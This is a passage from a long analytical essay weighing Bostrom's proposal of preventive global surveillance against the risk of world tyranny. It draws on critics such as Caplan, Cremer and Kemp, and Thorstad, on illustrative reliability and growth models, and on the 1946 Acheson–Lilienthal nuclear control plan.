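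Huemer accepts that political freedom has so far been almost entirely good. He says that the Soviet bloc had very little crime because everyone feared a state that was always spying on them, but that poverty and oppression far outweighed this advantage. He argues that this tradeoff changes once a lone criminal can kill millions. One reader questioned the bloc's official crime figures. Another recalled that his parents had seen almost no violence on their travels there, but a huge amount of bribery and theft of state property.

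He considers three responses:

- Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies. This has worked so far because there are few of them, nuclear weapons above all. It may fail when there are many and nobody can foresee every way of misusing them.
- Engineers could build defences. Here too, nobody can anticipate every threat, and attack is usually cheaper than defence. Huemer recounts how Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would just build more missiles, which cost less than the means of stopping them.
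- Everyone could live under close observation at all times, so that others could step in as soon as somebody began trying to destroy the world. Huemer adds that this must apply to government officials most of all.

Huemer leaves the fourth place on the list open for a better idea. One reader suggested making manufacturers liable for what their customers do, so that they would check buyers carefully. Others proposed changing human nature through genetics or upbringing. Huemer answered that evolution and culture already discourage suicide and murder and have made both rare, but not rare enough if each of 8 billion people can kill everyone else.

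The most damaging comment came from an anonymous reader, who wrote that the state has historically been the best tool for a small group that wanted to ruin whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said that this leaves open what to do about dangerous individuals, and that we need a solution to all the existential risks. But if monitoring reduces the danger from individuals by increasing the danger from states, the lack of a better idea is no reason to adopt it. The same reader pointed out that there may be no good solution, and that a stronger state could be worse than doing nothing.

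In the comments on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author considers a pathogen that could kill billions. The author argues that mass surveillance would be good only if governments actually used it to stop the pandemic and did no greater harm with it afterwards. The author thinks neither is very likely under any familiar form of government, and favors better vaccines instead.

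Huemer's demand that officials live under the same observation is the right response to this worry, but it is hard to meet because somebody has to act on what the cameras show. If they show the head of a world government plotting to stay in office, that leader's subordinates would have to make the arrest, with no outside power to help them.

### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan considered a world tyranny more than a decade before Bostrom's paper, in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom edited with Ćirković. In extracts that Econlib (2005) published while he was working on the chapter, Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist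 Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

Caplan asks whether these totalitarian regimes were bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky. He argues that such a regime survives its founder only if the next leaders believe in it too. As long as free countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders have contact with them or fall dangerously behind, but that contact demoralizes those leaders. A world state would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to keep up with. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that makes succession easier. In a later extract on Econlib, he suggests that a regime could use genetic tests to screen people for their political leanings instead of searching for sceptical thoughts.

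Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would also make succession easier, because a regime could watch its heirs for signs of doubt. In Caplan's terms, the two halves of Bostrom's remedy are more dangerous together than apart, because global governance could remove outside rivals and surveillance could detect both rebels and reformers.

Other writers point to further checks that a world government would lack. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy notes that a free country can unsettle a dictatorship just by setting an example, as happened in the Soviet bloc. The law professor Ilya Somin (2017) favours free trade and migration but opposes world government. His essay, also published by the Cato Institute as *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, stresses that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere.

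Caplan's historical evidence is thin, since he relies on three regimes, one of which fell to foreign armies. The other two softened after a dictator died, which fits his account, but two cases cannot show that foreign influence was the reason. A reader of the 2005 extracts argued that a world government would also lack a foreign enemy, which dictators have often used to justify emergency powers. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours accepts that totalitarians could capture institutions built to control dangerous technology. But it does not think this particularly likely, because a regime trying to make itself permanent would face serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad. Most resistance from abroad would disappear, however, if the regime already governed the world.

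Independent countries could provide global governance without a single world state by each running their own monitoring under a treaty. The rival states in Caplan's argument would then survive. But Bostrom's argument requires that no country opt out, however good its reasons. People could still move from a harsh regime to a milder one, but not escape surveillance altogether.

Caplan guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. When he quoted this estimate on Econlib (2008), he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for world government, and that those who want countries to unite against threats should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat".

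To support his caution, he notes that many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich gradually, while many that waged "total war" on it starved. The comparison is a good warning against drastic programmes when people can survive the wait for a slower solution, but it is a poor guide to dealing with a weapon that could kill a billion people in its first week.

### Who speaks for humanity

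Caplan worries about what a world government might become, while Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study catastrophic risk, worry about who would decide to create one. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024; first released in 2021) argues that their field relies too heavily on the values of a small and unusual group. Its research centres cluster around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and billionaires provide much of its funding. Some people would welcome the surveillance Bostrom describes and others would be appalled by it, and Cremer and Kemp think no small group of experts should decide for everyone.

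Cremer and Kemp also describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergencies to strengthen their own authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly widened official powers of surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The threat of nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers adjusted for each disaster's severity. That result is suggestive, but governments may use more powers where they already expect many deaths.

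Cremer and Kemp say that armed forces, powerful states and large technology firms are the main creators of catastrophic technologies and also control the means of surveillance. Preventive surveillance would therefore give the organizations most likely to cause a catastrophe more power over everyone else. This argument is persuasive for weapons that only states can build, but weaker for a Type-1 technology, which is dangerous because anyone can use it.

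Some critics would rather stop dangerous technologies than monitor everyone who might use them. They cite weather modification, which the United States used in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned its hostile use and seems to have curtailed further research. But the ban had to restrain only governments with aircraft and budgets, so it is little evidence of whether the world could suppress a discovery that spreads by blog post.

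Cremer and Kemp call surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". This overstates his position, but an official who read only his summary for policymakers could easily make the same mistake.

Their own democratic remedy is to have citizens' assemblies deliberate on such policies and wider groups of ordinary people approve them. They cite theoretical work suggesting that diverse groups can solve problems more accurately than more uniform groups of abler people, and they note that democracies prevent famines. Their examples also show that the kind of democracy matters a great deal, since an elected Congress passed the Patriot Act. A citizens' assembly might have been more careful, but it would have trouble debating a black ball that its members could not safely hear about.

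Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) raise a related objection in a reply to Sears, who had proposed a security policy centred on the survival of humankind. They draw on securitization theory, which studies how leaders gain permission for exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. For most of the past century, leaders invoked threats to the nation, and Hobson and Corry ask what happens when they invoke threats to humanity instead.

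Humanity has no government or parliament, so someone has to speak for it. Hobson and Corry fear that the strongest states would do so and pursue "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", which could create a global security elite working within existing hierarchies. They add that powerful countries have often committed violence in the name of humanity and civilization while excluding some peoples from both. Bostrom's remark about a dominant superpower describes almost exactly the arrangement they fear.

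They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, while a risk is a condition that might someday lead to harm. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the army withdraws, but a risk that consists of everything people might invent has no such end point. If governments treat risks as threats, exceptional powers can become normal.

Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the danger. This is a fair defence of Bostrom's reasoning, but it leaves open who would measure the danger. A government that wants more power has a reason to overstate it, and secrecy about black balls would make the government's claims hard to check.

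### Tyranny as a source of destroyers

Ćirković does not favor surveillance himself. If he is right about the Ye Wenjie effect, tyranny is both a catastrophe in itself and a cause of other catastrophes. He thinks totalitarianism radicalizes people in two ways. Some come to revel in destruction, as in the Spanish Falangist slogan "Long live death!". Others suffer under the regime and come to despise humankind.

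A vicious circle could result if the authorities respond to each new group of would-be destroyers with more surveillance. Ćirković recommends research on how to deradicalize such people. He suspects that those who turned against the world because they hated totalitarianism may be easier to win back, since their opposition shows some moral sense.

His main evidence for the effect is the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, but a novel cannot show how common a motive is, however believable it makes that motive. Even in this novel, totalitarianism is not the only thing that turns people against humanity, since radical environmentalism does the same to Ye Wenjie's chief collaborator, an American billionaire.

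Bostrom expected little benefit from halving the apocalyptic residual, and by the same reasoning, doubling it would increase the risk only modestly. Surveillance that stopped 99 of every 100 plotters would more than make up for a doubling in their number. The circle is most dangerous if some of the newly radicalized people work inside the surveillance system, where they know how to avoid detection.

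### Comparing the two catastrophes

A simple calculation with invented figures shows which assumptions determine whether the remedy is worse than the danger. In a world of 8 billion people, a disaster at Bostrom's threshold kills 1.2 billion. If each victim loses 40 years of life, the total loss is 48 billion years. Suppose the chance of such a disaster this century is 10 per cent and monitoring halves it. The expected benefit is 5 per cent of 48 billion, or 2.4 billion years of life.

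Suppose that a year under a world tyranny is worth a tenth less than a year of freedom. For 8 billion people, that equals losing 0.8 billion years of life annually, so 60 years of tyranny would be as bad as the disaster. The table shows the expected gain or loss from monitoring, in billions of years of life, for different chances that it leads to a tyranny that would not otherwise have arisen. All the figures are illustrative.

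| Added chance of world tyranny | If it lasts 50 years | If it lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| 1% | +2.0 | −5.6 |
| 10% | −1.6 | −77.6 |

If a tyranny would last 50 years, monitoring is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 6 percentage points to the chance of tyranny; if it would last 1,000 years, the limit is 0.3 points. Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about half a point per century. On these assumptions, monitoring that doubled that rate would add another half point, which is over the limit for a 1,000-year tyranny.

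A supporter of monitoring therefore has to believe that devastation is much more likely, that the system would prevent nearly all of it, or that tyrannies end fairly soon. For example, if the chance of devastation were 80 per cent and monitoring cut that chance by three-quarters, this would justify adding up to 3.6 percentage points to the risk of a thousand-year tyranny. An opponent has to believe that devastation is unlikely, that monitoring would not prevent much of it, or that a world tyranny would be very hard to remove.

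The harm from tyranny is just as uncertain. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century. At about a million a year, they would take some 1,200 years to kill as many people as one disaster at Bostrom's threshold. Those regimes ruled only part of the world, so a world regime could kill faster. Even so, most of the loss in the table comes from how billions of people would have to live. The estimated loss from tyranny would be a tenth as large if such a life were only 1 per cent worse than a free one, and five times as large if it were half as good.

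The calculation changes again if the danger is human extinction. Huemer supposes that humanity could last another million years with about 8 billion people alive at a time, or 100 trillion lives. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction then has an expected loss of 100 million lives. If surveillance reduced the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points, no tyranny of ordinary length could outweigh the benefit. But a tyranny could last for the whole million years. If it made every life a tenth worse, surveillance would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of such a tyranny by less than 50 points. If it made life no better than not existing, the limit would be 5 points. Huemer's large numbers therefore justify surveillance only if the tyranny would be temporary or fairly mild.

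Cremer and Kemp distrust such calculations. They argue that the probabilities are guesses, that expressing them as numbers makes them look more scientific than they are, and that an enormous imagined future can make almost any sacrifice look justified. They are right that the table cannot determine what a government should do, but it shows that pointing to the horror of either catastrophe does not settle the argument. Someone who believes that people have a right not to live under constant observation may also reject the exchange on moral grounds, whatever the figures.

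The table also omits the harm monitoring would do even if no tyranny ever came. Suppose that constant observation made ordinary life 1 per cent worse, because people were a little more guarded and conventional. Over a century, 8 billion people would lose the equivalent of 8 billion years of life, more than three times the benefit of 2.4 billion. Less crime and greater trust might offset some or all of this loss. Even if the system worked exactly as intended, this everyday effect could matter more than the risk of despotism.

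The length of a tyranny has the widest range of all these quantities, and a permanent vulnerability would tend to extend it. The regime could always say, perhaps truthfully, that switching off the cameras would let someone destroy civilization. Its opponents would have to take over the surveillance system without interrupting it and keep it running themselves, rather than tear it down as crowds have torn down the offices of other secret police.

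## Models and calculations: how reliable the watch must be and whether it can end

A surveillance regime would have to last as long as the danger it guards against, and the safety it provided would depend on how rarely it failed. The required duration and the level of safety can both be calculated, although most of the inputs are guesses.

### How a vulnerability closes

A vulnerability lasts until protective technology makes the damage tolerable or people lose the dangerous capability. Bostrom thinks protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible, so a world of "easy nukes" might stay vulnerable for ever unless its technology regressed.

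Technological regress would itself be a catastrophe, and it might not remove the danger, because, as Bostrom notes, ready-made bombs could outlast the ability to build new ones. The remaining way to end the surveillance is protective technology, which may never be developed.

Monitoring can stabilize the world by stopping the people who would use the weapon, but the vulnerability remains because the knowledge and materials still exist, and the danger returns if the monitoring stops. A temporary watch therefore makes sense only as a way to gain time for another solution. Bostrom suggests that if a new weapon needed specialist skills and equipment for its first few years, closer screening of laboratory staff could hold off the danger while states prepared a more lasting answer.

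### Misses and false alarms

An example with assumed figures shows how reliable the watch might have to be. Suppose that one person in a million would use a Type-1 weapon, as Bostrom guesses, so that a world of 8 billion people has 8,000 attackers. Suppose also that each makes one attempt, that the attempts succeed or fail independently, and that a single success is fatal to civilization. The expected number of successes is then 8,000 times the share of attempts that the watch misses. To keep that number at or below 0.01, the watch can miss at most 1.25 attempts in a million.

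| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 99.999875% | 0.01 | 99% |

Preventing 99.9 per cent of attacks would almost certainly still end in disaster where a single success could cause devastation, although a police force that prevented the same share of murders would be a great success. The required success rate is much lower for weapons that do less damage. If devastation required 300 ruined cities, and each attacker could ruin one, stopping a little over 96 per cent of attempts would keep the expected number of ruined cities below 300.

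A watch can miss fewer attackers by treating more behaviour as suspicious, but then it flags more innocent people. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the population, that is 8 million people, or 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept 100 innocent prisoners for each real plotter. That ratio requires a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, which still means 800,000 innocent people. A flag need not lead to prison, since officers could begin by asking for an explanation.

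These rates apply to the whole period in which the 8,000 attackers act. If the period is a year and software assesses everyone daily, each person has 365 chances of a false alarm. To keep the yearly false-alarm rate within 0.01 per cent, the software could raise only about one false alarm per 3.65 million assessments.

It is hard to achieve both rates at once. In one standard model of detection, everyone receives a suspicion score, and the scores of attackers and innocent people form two bell curves of equal width. The centres of the curves must be about 8.4 standard deviations apart for the system to miss only 1.25 attackers in a million while flagging only 0.01 per cent of innocent people. By comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by about two standard deviations. Real scores would not fit bell curves this closely at the extremes, so the model is only a rough guide to how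 different attackers would have to look from everyone else.

Human reviewers could clear many of the innocent people, but they would also clear some plotters. If they cleared one plotter in a thousand, eight of the 8,000 would go free, which is 800 times the allowance.

New attackers would also keep appearing. With about 130 million births a year, if one person in a million becomes an attacker, each year's births include about 130 future attackers. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years, the annual risk must be no more than about one in 10,000, so the watch could miss only about 0.8 attempts per million. Over the 1,000 years it would face about 130,000 attempts, by people who could learn from earlier failures.

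Even that is not existential security in Ord's sense, because a constant risk accumulates. At the same annual risk, the chance of survival falls to 35 per cent after 10,000 years and about 0.003 per cent after 100,000. If the risk instead halved every century from the same starting point, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe would be about 98 per cent.

### Why halving the residual achieves so little

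The example so far assumes that one successful attack is enough. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers a future weapon would need, which is why Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Suppose again that the number of attackers needed for devastation is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale, this time from 1 to 8,000. If *n* attackers get through, the probability of devastation is log *n* ÷ log 8,000. It takes about 13 doublings to get from 1 to 8,000, and halving the number who get through removes one doubling, or about 8 per cent of the risk. Bostrom's 10 per cent corresponds to ten doublings, a range ending near 1,000 attackers, and his 5 per cent to 20 doublings, a range ending near a million.

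The same formula gives the benefit of stopping attackers by surveillance.

| Share of attackers stopped | Number who get through | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 800 | 26% |
| 99% | 80 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 77% |

A watch that stops 99 of every 100 attackers thus leaves about half the risk. It is still far more useful than it would be if every weapon needed only one success.

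The result depends on where the range ends. Bostrom also suggests that a new weapon might be about equally likely to let an average person kill a million people, 10 million, 100 million, a billion or everyone. Killing 1.2 billion people, his threshold for devastation, would take 1,200, 120, 12, two or one attackers respectively. Halving the apocalyptic residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 would not prevent devastation in any of the five cases, because even the weakest weapon needs only 1,200 users. Stopping 99 per cent of the 8,000 would leave 80 attackers, too few to cause devastation in the two cases that require 1,200 or 120.

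Both versions assume that all attackers are equally able, that any measure removes them at random, and that total damage is the sum of the damage from each attack. If the half who gave up included most of the skilled ones, or if fewer attacks inspired fewer imitators, the benefit would be larger. Bostrom limits his estimate to first-order effects for this reason. The logarithmic scale also describes ignorance about weapons not yet invented. Once a weapon exists and people know what it can do, halving the number of attackers may be decisive or useless.

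### Whether the danger passes

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many civilizations might go through a "time of perils", in which they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines how much depends on whether such a period would end.

He first assumes that every century has the same value and the same risk *r* of human extinction. The expected future is then worth (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* centuries, which is only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent but 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life in both cases, because the survivors of a dangerous century then face others just as dangerous.

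In such a world, a temporary watch only postpones the danger. If surveillance removed all risk for five centuries and then ended with the threat unchanged, it would add five centuries to the expected value of the future. A permanent watch could add much more. Thorstad calculates that cutting the risk in every future century from 20 per cent to 2 per cent raises that value from four centuries to 49. If living under the watch made each century a tenth less valuable, the future would still be worth about 44. By this calculation, a permanent watch is better than a temporary one if the danger never fades. But the calculation assumes that the watch keeps working, and Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today, or their successors, would still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

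His second model assumes that the perils last for a limited number of centuries, after which the risk falls to a much lower level. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk during the perils is 20 per cent per century. The unit is the value of one century of human life.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
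| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82.0 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend and can expect a long life afterwards. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily danger lasted a year, survival would be so unlikely that the money would be better spent on enjoying the time left. A large temporary sacrifice is therefore easiest to justify when the danger is brief and the safety that follows is nearly complete.

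Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such safety are weak. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser or more united. Unity would help, because a world authority would care about everyone's survival, not just one nation's. But India and China each have more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so for them unification would multiply the number of lives at stake by less than seven. Even for a country with 5 per cent, the factor would be only 20. He thinks risk would have to fall by far more than that. Others hope that space settlements would protect humanity. These would guard against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at one in 10,000 over the next century and the total at one in six, mostly from human inventions. A pathogen, for example, could travel to Mars with the colonists.

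Thorstad sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks. Such an arrangement would be close to the regime Bostrom's critics fear. The risk could then stay low while the entity remained in control, without the underlying vulnerability closing.

### Growth and spending on safety

Economists have offered a more specific reason why the danger might fade. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air, a pattern called an environmental Kuznets curve. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) proposed that existential risk could follow the same path. Humanity might now be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

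Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model in a new paper with the same title. Technology determines how much society could consume, and this amount, *A*, grows at a steady rate. Society consumes a share *x* of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production or paying for pandemic detection. The risk of catastrophe at any moment is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, so it rises as technology improves and falls as society consumes a smaller share. A planner chooses *x* to balance present consumption against the value of survival.

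At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner spends nothing on safety and risk rises with technology. Later, people value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so the planner cuts *x* and risk begins to fall. Whether it falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with γ. Civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1, as many economists believe it is. In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5, the risk today is about 0.1 per cent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving for ever from today is about 65 per cent.

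Risk declines in the model because precautions keep expanding, and they never end. With the simulation's values, the share of potential output that people consume eventually halves about every 58 years. Total consumption still grows by about 0.8 per cent a year, but the share given up for safety approaches 100 per cent. If society dropped its precautions, the risk would jump above its previous peak, because the technology would be more dangerous than ever.

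Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also assumes that β is greater than α, which means that society can always reduce the risk by holding consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. If β is not greater than α, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls towards zero. The model shows what a rational society would do if the assumption held, but does not establish that it holds. A permanent vulnerability that no amount of spending could contain would violate it.

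Thorstad had raised three other objections to an earlier draft. The first was that it treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas the dangers that worry most people come from technology. The second was that safety research can also be dangerous, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. The third was that governments do not choose the best policy, because each would prefer others to pay for everyone's safety. The 2024 version answers the first objection by modelling technology itself as a source of risk. It does not answer the third, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusions.

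Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a stronger argument about halting progress. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping invention keeps the annual risk at its present level, and a constant risk eventually produces a catastrophe. They imagine returning the world to 1924. The annual risk might be lower, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, it would end in disaster. In the newest version of their paper (2025), they find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

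The conclusion is less clear if discovery itself is dangerous, as it partly is in Bostrom's urn, because stopping discovery avoids the next black ball. The 2024 paper includes a model of this case, in which complete stagnation is safest and faster growth can either raise or lower the risk. "Easy nukes" combines both dangers, because a single discovery creates a threat that persists.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk is spread over 20 years, spending 5 per cent of GDP annually could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile even if future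 generations are given no weight. Bostrom hoped worldwide monitoring would cost about 1 per cent of GDP, so expense alone is a weak objection to it, and whether it would work is a harder question.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) replace the single planner with firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the market is large enough, the firms race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Risk in this model depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technology, so growing wealth does not guarantee that anyone will spend it on safety.

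### Attack and defence at scale

A vulnerability could also close if defenders gain more from further investment than attackers do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks with formulas that relate each side's investment to its chance of winning. In both cases, increased investment by both sides favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

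Software is the clearest example. As an article in War on the Rocks explains, when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, attackers at first find more that defenders have missed. Eventually defenders find every discoverable flaw, and attackers have nothing left to exploit.

A simple calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and the defender have the same chance of finding each one. If that chance is 10 per cent, attackers can expect to find nine flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number rises to 25 at 50 per cent, then falls to nine at 90 per cent and about one at 99 per cent.

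A technology that behaved like this would make the world more vulnerable and then less so, and a temporary watch could cover the dangerous middle period. But the defender wins only because the number of flaws is limited, repairs work, users install them and nobody adds new flaws. These conditions may hold for a mature software program but are much less likely to hold for a city facing a nuclear bomb. A single remaining flaw is also tolerable only if exploiting it does limited damage.

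Strengthening defence also does not always make the world safer at every step. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* analyses two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much easier than attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires large arsenals and any war is big and damaging. When attackers have an overwhelming advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging. If this is right, an invention that reduced attackers' advantage from overwhelming to moderate could leave states worse off.

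*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and denies that technologies have a fixed balance at all. Missile shields, for example, are defensive but can be very destabilizing. The essay argues that peace depends more on statecraft than on invention, with partial exceptions for AI and especially biotechnology. This objection is persuasive for relations between states but less so for an apocalyptic residual, because statecraft works by bargaining and deterrence.

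### Fragility from harmless inventions

In all these models, the danger comes from weapons or dangerous discoveries. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that civilization could collapse without any black ball, because white and grey ones accumulate. New technologies depend on older ones, and engineers usually sacrifice spare capacity for efficiency when designing them. He suggests that if this continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

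A system that needs all *N* of its parts, each with an independent chance *F* of failing, fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*. With 50 parts and a 1 per cent chance of failure for each, that is about 39 per cent. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized chips and software on distant servers, and its neighbours may depend on the same suppliers. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

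In Manheim's account, collapse also requires that society cannot go back to simpler systems, that failures are rare enough for great complexity to build up between them, and that one failure spreads to others or many systems share a single weak point. Firms have too little reason to prevent this, because a company can lose no more than its own existence, however much damage its failure does to everyone else. He presents these conditions as plausible and grants that easier detection of weak points or a shift towards sturdier technology would refute his hypothesis. His examples of shared weakness are real, but harms such as a shortage of car paint fall far short of the collapse of civilization.

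Manheim points out that preventive policing would do nothing against this kind of collapse, since nobody has to intend it. A worldwide monitoring system could even add to the problem, because it would be a complex system on which everyone's survival depended. The earlier calculation assumed that the system missed each attacker independently. If the same software ran everywhere, one faulty update could disable the whole system at once. Suppose the system were otherwise perfect, and each of the 130 plots a year could be detected at only one moment. To keep the annual risk at 0.0001, the system could be out of action for only about 26 seconds a year. Plots that took weeks to prepare would leave more time for repairs.

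### When the watch could stop

Together, Bostrom's definitions and these models imply that a government could safely end the monitoring only if four conditions held:

1. Some defence that works without monitoring keeps the damage from every known weapon tolerable. If one success would be fatal and 130 people a year would try, the defence could fail only about 0.8 times in a million, the same standard that the watch had to meet.
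2. The defence protects everyone and will last, without depending on a supply chain or software system that could fail everywhere at once.
3. No new vulnerability is likely to open, or each would give enough warning for states to rebuild the watch.
4. Nobody has finished weapons in storage, ready for the day the monitoring stops.

The third condition may be the hardest to meet, because a general watch must continue as long as any vulnerability is open. Suppose dangerous technologies appeared at random, once a century on average, and each remained a threat for two centuries on average. In the long run, the world would have no open vulnerabilities only about 14 per cent of the time. If some vulnerabilities were permanent, there would eventually be no more periods without one.

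A long period without attacks would be poor evidence that the conditions held, because a working watch would prevent successful attacks even if the danger remained. The more reliable the watch, the weaker this evidence would be. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the danger has gone and that it remains behind a watch with an annual risk of 0.0001. After a century without a catastrophe, the observer should lower the probability that the danger remains only from 50 to 49.7 per cent. After 1,000 years, it would still be about 47 per cent.

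The number of plots the authorities intercept would be more informative. If it fell from 130 a year to zero and stayed there for decades, fewer people might be trying. But plotters might instead have learned to avoid detection, or some less determined ones might be waiting for the watch to end. Past plots are also a poor guide to a weapon that someone invents next year.

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* raises a similar problem about war. It argues against taking reassurance from the lack of a clear long-run trend in rates of death in conflict, because those deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defence. Few people may die because attack is difficult, or because both sides are too frightened to attack. If Manheim is right, calm can even be a bad sign, because when failures are rare, systems have time to become more complex, which makes the eventual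 failure larger.

Turning off the monitoring would provide better evidence, but slowly and at great risk. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the annual risk without it was below 0.0001, people would need about 28,000 years without a catastrophe. They could instead test the replacement defence directly, but showing that it failed less than 0.8 times in a million would take about 3.7 million realistic trials without a failure. Those trials could include only the methods of attack that the testers had thought of.

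A government could also switch off the monitoring in one region and see what happened. That might be tolerable if the worst outcome were the loss of a city. But if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a failed trial in one region would be the catastrophe the monitoring was meant to prevent.

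## Historical cases: nuclear control, biological weapons and groups seeking mass killing

The length and strictness of preventive surveillance depend on how many people want to cause mass destruction, how quickly states can cooperate and whether inspection could ever stop. There is some historical evidence on all three. Governments have tried to control nuclear weapons since 1946 and have had a treaty against biological weapons since the 1970s. A few small groups and individuals have tried to kill on a large scale.

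### The plan to own the world's uranium

In January 1946 the American secretary of state appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee passed the question to five consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and were chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

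The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for power stations involves many of the same steps as making material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with a legal plant. A single large enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably of students too. The consultants doubted that able people would take such dreary jobs, and expected host countries to resent foreigners whose questions all implied bad faith.

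They also thought that inspectors who did no research would fall behind the technology and wouldn't know to look for new types of factory. The software in Bostrom's Panopticon would have the same difficulty with new inventions.

The consultants proposed putting the dangerous parts of the industry under international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries and all plants that could make bomb material, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could do the rest under licence, including medical research, small reactors and some power stations. The consultants expected the Authority's own plants to produce about half of any atomic power.

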